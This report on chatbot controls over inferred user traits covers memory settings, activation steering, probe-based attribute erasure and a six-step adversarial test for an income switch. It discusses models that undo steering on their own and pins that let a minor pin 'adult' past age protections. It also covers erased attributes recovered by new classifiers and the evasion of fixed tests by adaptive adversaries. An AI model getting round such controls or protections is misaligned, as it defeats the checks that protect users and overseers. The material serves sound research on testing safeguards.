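| Corrects the memory summary | The information ChatGPT may use later | The original chats and files |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The source of the information |
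| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it for personalization | Mentions of it in past chats |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalizing from memory | Past chats and some safety uses of context |
| Starts an unpersonalized temporary chat | ChatGPT ignores memories and custom instructions | Some safety uses of context |

These controls go further than TalkTuner's in that they last beyond one conversation, and a list of sources below a reply can show which chat, file or email contributed to it. But OpenAI warns that the sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, and that the summary may leave out things ChatGPT remembers. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, stored files and any connected apps.

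Correcting a stored note doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will act on the correction either. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show ChatGPT's score for adhering to users' preferences rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That is a large improvement, but ChatGPT may still ignore many preferences.

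Style settings are a separate control. In late 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's set of personalities, such as "Professional" and "Candid", and added adjustments for traits such as warmth. Users can also write custom instructions about themselves and how ChatGPT should respond. The style settings change how the chatbot writes, but the model still infers things about the user.

None of the memory controls would have helped the man who got dress suggestions. He hadn't told the chatbot his gender, so there may have been no saved note about it to correct. With memory turned off, the model would have made the same guess from his messages. His best option in ChatGPT would be to state his gender in the chat or in his custom instructions.

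Ogbogu (2026), a Harvard undergraduate, sees the same gap in American privacy law in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*. Rights to access, correct and delete information work only if someone can find the information and change it, but a model's ability to infer things is spread across its internal representations. Ogbogu therefore wants regulators to audit what models can infer as well as what companies store. His argument is strongest for a model's general ability to guess people's income or health. It applies less to a guess about one person in one conversation, which a company could let that person change without removing the general ability.

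### Why access to the model matters

As of October 2026, no major provider appears to let ordinary users steer a model's activations. Anthropic came close in 2024, when it briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that it had steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge, but users could not change the strength of the steering. Providers may use steering internally without announcing it.

Customers of a hosted chatbot can't add steering controls themselves, because they have no access to the model's activations. Bo and colleagues left closed models out of their study for the same reason. Anyone can steer an open model, whose weights (the numbers set during training) are available to download. Chen and colleagues ran all of TalkTuner on a single data-center graphics processor, and training each probe took about three minutes.

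A provider already has that access and could offer pins without publishing its weights. Users would have to trust the provider's claim that pinning "male" changed the intended inference and no others, unless the provider also gave outside testers access to the activations. At the 2025 Harvard workshop that Weaver describes, participants proposed giving users access to the traits that a chatbot infers about them, and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. Outsiders would find it hard to check the first proposal without something like the second.

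This also limits what the public can learn from the existing research. The user studies were done with Llama-2-Chat-13B and Gemma-2-9b, which are much smaller and older than the models behind today's leading chatbots. Outsiders can't repeat the studies on those chatbots unless the companies that run them cooperate.

### Which inferences users could set

A provider that offered steering would still have to decide which inferences users could control. The choice is easiest when the user's own answer is more reliable than the model's inference and the user would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Examples include his clothing preferences, his budget for a trip and how much economics he already knows. A user who overstates his budget will mostly waste his own time looking at hotels he can't afford.

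Age is different because providers use it to protect minors, who may misstate it. In January 2026, OpenAI began using an age-prediction system in ChatGPT that adds protections for accounts it classifies as likely belonging to someone under 18. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the estimate by confirming their age with a selfie. TalkTuner would let a 13-year-old pin "adult" with one click and no evidence.

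A provider could let anyone ask for answers suited to a younger person but require proof from users who ask to be treated as older. It could also keep two ages, one that the user sets for tone and examples and one that determines which protections apply. Keeping two ages would work only if the protections didn't depend on the model's own inference about age. If the model decides that a topic is unsuitable for a child, steering that inference toward "adult" would change the decision too.

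Models also rely on a user's perceived intent when deciding what to refuse, so a provider can't simply let users set that inference. OpenAI already limits users' control for safety reasons. Turning off memory or personalization doesn't disable its limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations. Parents with linked accounts can also manage some of a teenager's memory settings, so the person in the chat isn't always the one who controls them.

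Leakage makes it difficult to let users set some inferences while keeping others out of their control. For example, a 14-year-old might use a seemingly harmless education control to pin "college and beyond" and get a fuller explanation of chemistry. Because a college education correlates with adulthood, the pin could also raise the model's estimate of her age. Before offering the education control, a provider would have to measure how much it changes the age estimate and whether it weakens the protections for minors.

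## Experiments under pressure: contradiction, resistance and recovery of removed information

After a man pins his gender as "male", he may keep mentioning whatever made the chatbot guess "female", so the pin has to hold even when his own messages contradict it. It may also have to overcome resistance from the model, because large models sometimes abandon a steered answer and start again. If he asks the chatbot to ignore his gender altogether, he may want to know whether the inference has been removed or only hidden, which researchers test by trying to recover it.

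### When later messages contradict the setting

Models seem to revise their inferences about users quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested Llama-3.2-3B on 96 invented conversations in which the first two messages came from a person in one age group and the next three from a person in another, such as a child asking about dinosaurs and then his mother. The change was announced in half the conversations. After each exchange, a probe estimated the user's age group from the model's activations. The estimate switched to the new group almost at once when the change was announced, and within two exchanges on average when it wasn't.

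The probe was trained on TalkTuner's age conversations, where Garg's word counts performed as well as the probes, so its readings may have followed the wording of the latest messages rather than a conclusion about the user. In support of this doubt, the reading switched to "adolescent" immediately in every conversation where an adolescent took over, perhaps because the probe classifies a mixture of childish and adult messages as adolescent. In one conversation that passed from a child to an adult, it read "adolescent" well after the adult had started typing.

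In the same project, attempts to steer the model to revise its inference more slowly or more quickly gave inconclusive results. No published study seems to have tracked a pinned user attribute turn by turn through a long conversation, so there is no good estimate of how long a pinned attribute stays fixed.

Such a study would need to measure how far contradictory cues can lower a pinned reading in total. Suppose the reading for "male" starts at 0, the pin adds 8, and each message with a feminine cue subtracts 1.5. After five such messages the reading is 0.5, or 62%, and after six it is −1, or 27%, so the pin has failed although the user never turned it off. But if the cues can subtract at most 5 in total, the reading stays at 3 (95%) or above however long the conversation lasts. An edit that resets the reading to a fixed value, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, would avoid this problem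 at the layer where it acts, though later layers could still draw on the cues.

The nearest thing to a persistence test is the work of Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose steering toward a user's stated group usually held after six rounds of contrary stereotypes. Steering toward "no information" was much less dependable, and its effect on Llama varied enormously between groups. These are the shares of conversations in which the model rated the stereotyped group as the likeliest ending to the test sentence:

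| Cues in the conversation suggest | Without steering | Steered toward "no information" |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| A man | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| A child | 47.2% | 70.4% |
| A teenager | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Llama rarely chose "male" in this test, even when the cues were masculine and nothing had been steered, so it was probably choosing "female" by default. If so, a user who selected "unknown" would usually have got "female", and the fall for men would not show that steering worked.

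A pin could also fail because its direction changes meaning during the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions for features such as factuality. A model could represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened to information the conversation was about, while the representation of generic facts mostly stayed the same. Replaying a script written by a different model could produce similar changes. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

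Those experiments didn't cover age or gender, and a model's representation of a user's gender may well be more stable than its representation of whether a disputed claim is true. Still, a designer who tests a pin only on opening messages can't assume it will have the same effect on the twentieth.

### When the model restarts a steered answer

The model can also undo some of the effect of steering without help from the user. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering was still on. A stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics, suggests that the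 steering still had some effect.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers took 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered five models while they answered:

1. They picked a feature at random from a sparse autoencoder, leaving out abstract features and any that the request would naturally activate.
2. They added that feature's direction to the activations at every token of the reply. They had set the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average.
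3. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored how well each attempt answered the question.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the last attempt scored higher than the first. The researchers call this restarting and improving endogenous steering resistance. The other four models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, did it less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the behavior isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

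The 3.8% figure depends heavily on steering strength. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and very strong steering produces repetitive text that the model seldom recovers from. Restarts were most common just below the strength at which first attempts scored 30.

### The 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model involved. They shuffled the unsteered answers to the 38 requests so that each request was followed by the answer to a different one. They found 26 features whose activity differed between these mismatched pairs and the correct pairs. They set all 26 to zero during steering and counted the restarts again.

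| Condition | Replies with more than one attempt | Replies that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, random features set to zero | – | 4.2% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 features cut repeated attempts by about 25%, while the quality of first attempts hardly changed. Removing random features that were about equally active had no such effect. On 20 new requests, removing the same features reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%, so the result doesn't depend on the requests the researchers used to find the features.

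Only about half of these features were more active when the answer didn't match the request, and the other half were mostly less active. Three-quarters of the repeated attempts still occurred after the features were removed, so something else must account for most of the behavior. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to call the features an off-topic detector.

The off-topic text itself partly explains why the model restarts its answer. The researchers copied the opening of an answer that had gone off topic into a fresh reply and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. The model therefore doesn't need to detect the edit to its activations in order to restart, and steering makes restarts both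 rarer and less successful.

For 447 successful restarts, the researchers compared three pieces of steered text for relevance to the question. A reply with no help scored 8.7, a continuation of a clean opening scored 30.4, and the text after the model's own restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. Something else may contribute to the rest, but its effect is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose these 447 cases for having improved after the restart and made no such selection for the other two conditions.

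### What resistance would mean for a pin

McKenzie and colleagues think resistance could protect a model from someone who edits its activations to make it misbehave. But it could also weaken edits meant to make the model more honest or fair, since the model cannot distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones.

These experiments steered topics, not user attributes. An answer about body positions is clearly wrong for a question about probability. Pinning the user's gender might change a recommendation from a dress to trousers, but the answer would still be about clothes, so the steering would be much less likely to trigger a restart. The risk of a restart is greater when an edit makes the answer conflict with the request, as when TalkTuner cut a ten-day trip to eight days. In that case, the user would benefit if the model restored the missing days.

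The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a reply that drifted back toward "female" without comment. The researchers tried a broader judge for gradual recovery but dropped it because it rated recovery much higher than people did. On the samples it scored highest, it averaged 8.2 and human raters averaged 3.3. How often models recover silently is therefore unknown. Silent recovery would also be harder for users to deal with, because they have little chance of noticing it without a "wait" in the reply.

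The results also suggest that steering may be less reliable in larger models. The only model that restarted often was the largest, but five models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which steering was less effective in larger Llama 2 models. Nearly all the experiments on user attributes described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

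Llama-3.3-70B made more than four times as many repeated attempts when it was told to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic. A company might put a similar instruction in its system prompt for unrelated reasons and weaken its own pins without realizing it. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

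### Recovering an attribute after removal

Research on recovering erased attributes predates chatbots with control panels, and most of it concerns small text classifiers. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the first network's internal representation. The first network learned to do its own task while making the adversary fail.

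This worked by the usual measure, because the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance on the balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time and the attacker 56.0%, although both had the same design and used the same data.

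| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no removal | Attacker's accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Removal eliminated more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender. On new tweets not used in training, the attacker recovered race 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% originally. Using five adversaries at once lowered the original 56.0% to 54.8%, but none of the variations removed all the information.

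The attacker probably succeeded because it learned from a fixed representation. The adversary had to learn from one that the first network kept changing to defeat it, so its failure showed only that it could not keep up with those changes. The race labels were also unusually easy to recover because they came largely from dialect. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand".

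### Hidden in the neighbors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined an edit much closer to directional ablation. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, and some place "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he". One popular repair removed the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lay along a "he minus she" direction. Another trained new vectors with most of the gender information confined to one number, which users could discard.

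Both methods worked as intended along the gender direction. But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the methods had moved all of these words in much the same way. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words originally most strongly associated with one gender and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups without giving it any gender information. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.

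| | Groups match gender | Classifier recovers gender |
|---|---|---|
| Before setting the direction to zero | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| After | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary vectors, for comparison with the second method | 100% | 98.65% |
| Vectors trained by the second method | 85.6% | 96.53% |

They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. They tested the most stereotyped words, so the figures would be lower for the vocabulary as a whole. But the problem probably also affects chatbots. A conversation that makes a model infer that the user is female may also leave traces of dresses, recipes and childcare in its activations, and deleting one gender direction leaves the associations among those topics intact.

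### A probe that removes the wrong thing

Removal can fail because of the classifier that guides it. A classifier trained to detect gender will use a person's profession if that improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when information about gender alone would give perfect accuracy.

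The reason is that common training methods reward a probe for separating groups by a wide margin as well as for getting the labels right. Let each person's activations be two numbers, one for profession and one for gender:

| Person | Activations | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Man A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man B | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Woman C | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman D | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

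The second number identifies everyone's gender correctly, but a probe that used only that number would have a margin of 1, the distance from A or C to the boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Removing that direction deletes legitimate information about the professions of A and C and fails to hide the genders of B and D, which are still obvious from the sign of the second number.

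Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on real text. They started with classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted attribute, so a good removal method should not have affected performance. But whenever the attribute and the task were correlated, repeated rounds of iterative nullspace projection reduced a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to guessing. On two sets of tweets, classification accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping when accuracy began to fall didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where a classifier looked for number words and the unwanted attribute was sentence length, stopping at that point left the classifier more dependent on length than before.

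According to the same paper, the right baseline for a recovery test depends on how often the attribute matches the task's labels. If they match 80% of the time, a representation that contains only the labels still predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy, so the baseline is 80%, not 50%. Kumar and colleagues point out that successful recovery does not prove that the attribute affects the model's answers.

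### Newer tests on language models

Recent methods are much better at preventing recovery. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, and in some settings probe accuracy fell almost to chance, but keeping fewer dimensions also removes other information.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove only the attribute. An encoder network compresses a language model's activations into a new vector, z. A decoder network receives z and the person's gender and has to rebuild the original activations. Training penalizes any statistical dependence between z and gender. Since the decoder gets the gender separately, z only needs to hold the remaining information.

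They tested this on short biographies, using new classifiers to recover gender from z and to predict each person's profession. Gender accuracy was about 56% for BERT, 57% for DeepSeek-7B, 58% for GPT-2 and 63% for Llama-3.2-1B. They regard the BERT result as roughly chance. The method also kept more useful information than competing methods. With BERT, profession accuracy was 74%, compared with 61% for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method at a similar level of gender accuracy.

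The 63% for Llama may reflect what its vectors retain about profession rather than a failure of erasure. They also predicted professions best, with 81% accuracy, and a person's profession is a clue to their gender. The method's guarantee assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, but demographic attributes rarely are. In the researchers' simulations, small departures from that assumption did only slight damage.

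The decoder can also set an attribute, because giving it a different gender produces activations for the same biography with the gender changed. When the researchers adapted this to text generation, though, they didn't continue from the rebuilt activations, since small errors would pile up from token to token. They kept the original activations h and added only the difference that the switch makes:

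h′ = h + β × (decoder's output for the new value − decoder's output for the old value)

At strength β = 1, h′ consists of the converted activations plus whatever the decoder failed to rebuild. That remainder could still contain the old attribute, and nothing in training prevents this. The method worked well for its most fully tested purpose, reducing toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.163 to 0.074 with a small loss of fluency. But low recovery of the old attribute from z gives little evidence about how much can be recovered from h′, which is what a chatbot would use.

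The corresponding test is missing for user attributes. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still detect race or gender after their ablations, and they acknowledge that their measures can't show whether the information was removed or only hidden.

### An answer that doesn't show the attribute, and a model that doesn't hold it

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to ignore her gender and gets five film recommendations with no sign of a stereotype. She can't tell from the list whether the model has lost the inference or still holds it in a form that didn't affect these recommendations. The difference may appear only when she asks for career advice, if that answer draws on a different direction from the one the control deleted.

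Even after a perfect edit to one layer, an unedited part of the model could infer a user's gender again from the conversation. Karvonen and Marks made this harder by editing every layer and every token, but they tested only whether the hiring gap closed, not whether race could still be recovered.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. The man who only wants menswear loses nothing if a probe could still recover "female", as long as that inference never affects his answers. Concealment is worse for someone who relies on the control across many kinds of request, because the inference could come back with each new one. It could also come back when the steering is off, for example if the company later runs the model without it to write notes about the user for future chats. Neither concealment nor removal gives the user privacy from the company, which still has the conversation.

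## How to test a control mechanism against an adversary

In the recovery experiments described above, erased attributes seemed gone until someone trained a new classifier to detect them. A control panel can likewise seem to work if its designers test it only on the cases they had in mind while building it. The six-step procedure below therefore uses a tester who tries to make the control fail. The running example is a hypothetical switch labeled "do not infer my income" in an assistant that recommends flights.

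People would have a use for such a switch. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked for recommendations, including flights between Denver and Chicago. The requests didn't mention income or tell the models to consider wealth, and every model chose from the same 200 flights. With access to full profiles, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for poor users. For GPT-5.5, the difference was $92.

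### Step 1: state the claim

The label could mean that the assistant's answers ignore income or that the model holds no estimate of income, and one can be true without the other. In the flight tests, GPT-5-nano looked up users' financial information, but its recommendations for wealthy users cost only $13 more.

For answers, the designer might claim:

*When the switch is on, two users who make the same request, but whose conversations suggest different incomes, get flights whose average prices differ by at most $20.*

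The claim also has to specify what may still affect the answer. A user who asks for flights under $150 presumably wants the assistant to respect that limit. The claim should cover clues such as a person's job, too. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about employment, GPT-5.5's gap in monthly insurance premiums rose from $122 to $171. They suspect that the models relied more on the remaining financial information.

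Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses against deliberately misleading inputs, that a claim about a defense must be one that an experiment could contradict. "Income never matters" meets this standard because one contrived conversation would refute it, but no experiment could contradict "reduces the influence of income where appropriate". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also begins its five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse by having developers state their requirements.

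The claim that the model holds no estimate is much harder to support. One testable version is that no classifier of a specified type, trained on activations recorded while the switch is on, predicts income better than always guessing the most common income group. But a classifier may detect the user's wording instead of the model's conclusion, as TalkTuner's probes may have done, so a model with no estimate could still fail. If the model can't pass this test, the designer should change the switch's label to "do not use my income".

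### Step 2: name the adversary and its access

Carlini and colleagues describe an adversary by its goals, its knowledge and what it is able to do. For the income switch, there are at least four to consider:

| Source of pressure | What it can do | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | Add cues that suggest a different income | Whether prices follow the cues |
| The company running the assistant | Write hidden instructions about what to recommend | Whether the instructions override the switch |
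| Someone who can read the activations | Train classifiers on them | Whether they reveal income |
| A developer who trains the model further | Reward answers that fit the user | Whether the switch still works afterward |

A user can act as the adversary unintentionally, for example by mentioning a skiing holiday, which adds an income cue. Longer conversations aren't always harder tests, if emails are a guide. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to infer wealth from an inbox, the gap in flight prices was $248 after it had opened two emails and $59 when it could read all of them.

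Further training is easy to overlook because it happens after the test. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots personalized through their system prompts, warns that personalizing a model through training could produce qualitatively different behavior. A steering vector fitted to the old weights may also work poorly with the new ones. The provider should therefore repeat the test after each update, since a result applies only to the version tested.

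The tester should know how the switch works, including its direction, layer and strength. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle: security researchers assume that an adversary will eventually learn the design, so the protection can't depend on keeping it secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A steering vector shared by all customers is a poor candidate for such a secret, since anyone with a copy of the model could probably train a similar one.

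A failure refutes the designer's claim only if the adversary stayed within the access that the claim allows. If the designer claimed only that the switch would withstand cues in the conversation, a failure after the model is retrained doesn't refute that claim, though users would still want to know about it.

### Step 3: set the baselines

A small income gap with the switch on could have several causes, so the tester needs comparisons.

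| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No edit | How large the gap was to begin with |
| A random vector of equal size | How much of the change comes from disturbing the activations at all |
| A plain instruction to ignore income | Whether typing a sentence would work as well |
| A classifier that sees only the text | How much the wording gives away about income |

*RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, includes an unmodified model and a plain instruction among its eight baselines. A text-only classifier shows how much can be inferred about the user from wording alone, which matters if the designer claims that the model holds no estimate of the user.

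Random vectors can have surprisingly large effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested steering Qwen3-14B to stop agreeing with users' false claims. Random vectors nearly perpendicular to the real one produced 26.5% of its effect on average. If the income switch narrows the price gap by $100 and random vectors narrow it by $26, only about $74 of the change is due to the direction itself.

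Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a switch deletes a direction, deleting a random direction is a poor comparison, because little of the activations lies along a random direction and deleting it usually changes almost nothing. The tester should match the size of the change instead.

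Beating random vectors doesn't show that the designer has found the right direction. In the same experiment, vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect. An "income" vector could therefore work fairly well while mostly representing education, so the tester should also try vectors for education and age.

Priyanshu and colleagues found that when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. An exact price limit brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results suggest that wording matters, but the researchers didn't test an instruction to ignore wealth.

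Withholding the financial information worked better still, cutting the gaps on flights from as much as $198 to $20 or less. The tester should include withholding as a baseline wherever the assistant gets its cues from files or emails. If the switch does worse than disconnecting a bank account, users are better off disconnecting the account. They don't have that option when the cues are in the conversation itself, which is where a switch would be most useful.

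The tester should also check what information the control receives during the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit guardrails deserve for a model's refusals, found that a guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on the text in one internal slot. If the income switch relies on a list of income cues, its designers shouldn't compile the list from the test conversations.

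### Step 4: measure everything together

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that existing steering benchmarks each cover only some of what matters. A designer could choose the one on which a control looks best. It is safer to fix every measure and pass mark before seeing any results. These pass marks are only examples:

| Measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect | Change only the income cues | Prices within $20 in 99% of pairs |
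| Leakage | Ask about age, gender and education with the switch on and off | At most 2% of answers change |
| Side effects | Compare accuracy, length, refusals and respect for stated budgets | No drop larger than 1 percentage point, and length within 5% |
| Persistence | Repeat the request during a conversation full of income cues | Holds for all twenty turns in 95% of conversations |

If the assistant varies its answers at random, the tester should first run the same conversation twice to see how much prices and answers differ.

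The price gap between wealthy and poor users can be misleading by itself, so the tester should compare both groups' prices with those recommended without any personal information. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, flights cost wealthy users $85 more than this baseline and poor users $51 less, a gap of $136. A switch that raised poor users' prices by $136 would close the gap, but everyone would then pay $85 more than if the assistant knew nothing about them.

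Luo and colleagues found a similar problem by presenting each fact twice, once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. In all four combinations of model and measure, their steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the models may simply have become more inclined to disagree.

Ren and colleagues passed a persona prompt only if it met three requirements. Unwanted shifts had to occur in at most 5% of scenarios, the prompt had to keep at least 90% of the intended effect, and the model had to follow any unrelated preference stated in the prompt. They then used ten-turn dialogues with eight commercial models to test an instruction that limited the scope of each attribute. The instruction reduced unwanted shifts in all eight models, but only three kept the shifts small and the intended effect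 strong at every turn.

Side effects also need testing under difficult conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should preserve:

- the model's general abilities
- its behavior on closely related tasks
- that related behavior when the inputs are unusual or misleading

One of their experiments steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models did this more often, and they stayed fluent and still answered accurately without a text. But they also became more likely to be misled by irrelevant text, which the usual checks would have missed. For the income switch, a tester could check whether the assistant still keeps to a stated budget when the conversation also contains prices unrelated to the trip.

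Prices are easy to compare, but measuring leakage and side effects often requires a judge. Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three human raters. Its macro-F1 was 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required, so they treated its verdicts as descriptive only. The tester should run this check before relying on an AI judge, and should also repeat the measurements on new prompts. When Ong and colleagues built their side-effect matrices from two separate sets of prompts, the matrices were similar but not identical, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

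### Step 5: let an informed tester look for failures

So far the tester has run a fixed set of tests. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the control and designs new tests around its likely weaknesses. Security researchers came to insist on adaptive evaluation because so many defenses passed fixed tests and then failed adaptive ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defenses for language models have repeatedly failed in this way. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against an uninformed adversary "necessary but not sufficient". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline that can miss what a well-resourced adversary would do.

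Privacy research offers a close parallel to the income switch. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defenses meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training data. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more information against most of the defenses, so earlier tests had underestimated the leaks. The same reconstructed images could also get very different privacy scores depending on the evaluator.

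For the income switch, the search could go like this:

1. The designer finishes the switch and stops changing it.
2. The tester divides the prompts at random into an open set and a sealed set.
3. The tester explores the open set, concentrating on places where the switch seems likely to be weak, such as topics missing from its training data.
4. The tester writes down the kinds of failure found and checks how often they occur in the sealed set.
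5. The designer repairs the switch, and the tester searches again with new prompts.

Sealed prompts also prevent designers from tuning a control to the test. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) randomly split its questions into two parts five times, each time choosing the layers and steering strength on one part and reporting results on the other.

Suppose the tester finds 12 failures among 200 prompts and the designer repairs the switch until all 200 pass. The repair may have fixed the underlying weakness or only the failures on those 12 prompts, and rerunning the same 200 can't show which. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect attacks on language models, requires researchers to use new data for any second round of adversarial training and to report that round as a separate development result.

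Testers may not have time to adapt their tests to every part of a system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports which defenses it couldn't test adaptively within its budget, and an evaluation of the income switch should do the same.

### Step 6: report the failure rate and the worst case

Even a perfect score in a small test allows a substantial failure rate. TalkTuner's age and education pins each succeeded on all 30 test questions. To find the lower end of the exact 95% interval, we look for the success rate r at which a perfect score would occur only 2.5% of the time:

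r³⁰ = 0.025, so r = 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 0.884

The true success rate could therefore be as low as about 88%.

A per-turn rate can also make a control seem more dependable than it is. If the switch holds 97% of the time per turn and the turns are independent, the chance that it lasts twenty turns is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

To last twenty turns 95% of the time, it would have to hold on 99.74% of individual turns. This table combines the two calculations:

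| Tests in a row without a failure | Lowest success rate in the 95% interval | Chance of lasting twenty independent turns at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88.4% | 9% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 48% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 93% |

Turns in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the 3% of turns that fail are all in the same few conversations, the switch could last all twenty turns in 97% of conversations. If no conversation has more than one failure, it lasts in only 40%, because 20 × 3% = 60% of conversations contain a failure. The per-turn rate is the same in both cases, so the tester should run whole conversations and count how many have no failure. If 97 of 100 conversations have none, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 91% to 99%.

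Averages can also hide a group of users for whom the switch works less often. Suppose the switch works on 970 of 1,000 prompts, but all 30 failures are among the 100 prompts that mention debt. The overall success rate is 97%, but the rate for prompts that mention debt is only 70%. People who mention debt may also have the most reason to use the switch.

The topic with the worst result in a test may have done badly by chance. If a switch works 97% of the time on each of ten topics and is tested on 30 prompts per topic, the chance that at least one topic shows three or more failures is about 46%. The tester should therefore retest the worst topic on new prompts before concluding that the switch is weaker there.

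Confidence intervals assume that the prompts are a random sample, so they don't apply to failures that someone searched for. If a tester finds 40 failures in a week of deliberate searching, we can't infer how often ordinary users would encounter one. But random testing can miss failures that an adversary would find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary might be able to cause one at will. A good report therefore gives the failure rate on random prompts and, separately, the worst failure the tester found and how much effort it took to find.

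### What a passed test doesn't prove

An income switch that passes on flight prices may still fail on other requests, such as those for insurance.

A clean result may also come from a weak test. If the switch fails on 1% of prompts, 30 random prompts will include a failure only about 26% of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend checking that a test can detect planted effects of known size before concluding that there is nothing to find. The designer of the income switch could secretly weaken it on one topic and see whether the tester notices. If the tester misses the weakness, there is good reason to distrust their other negative results.

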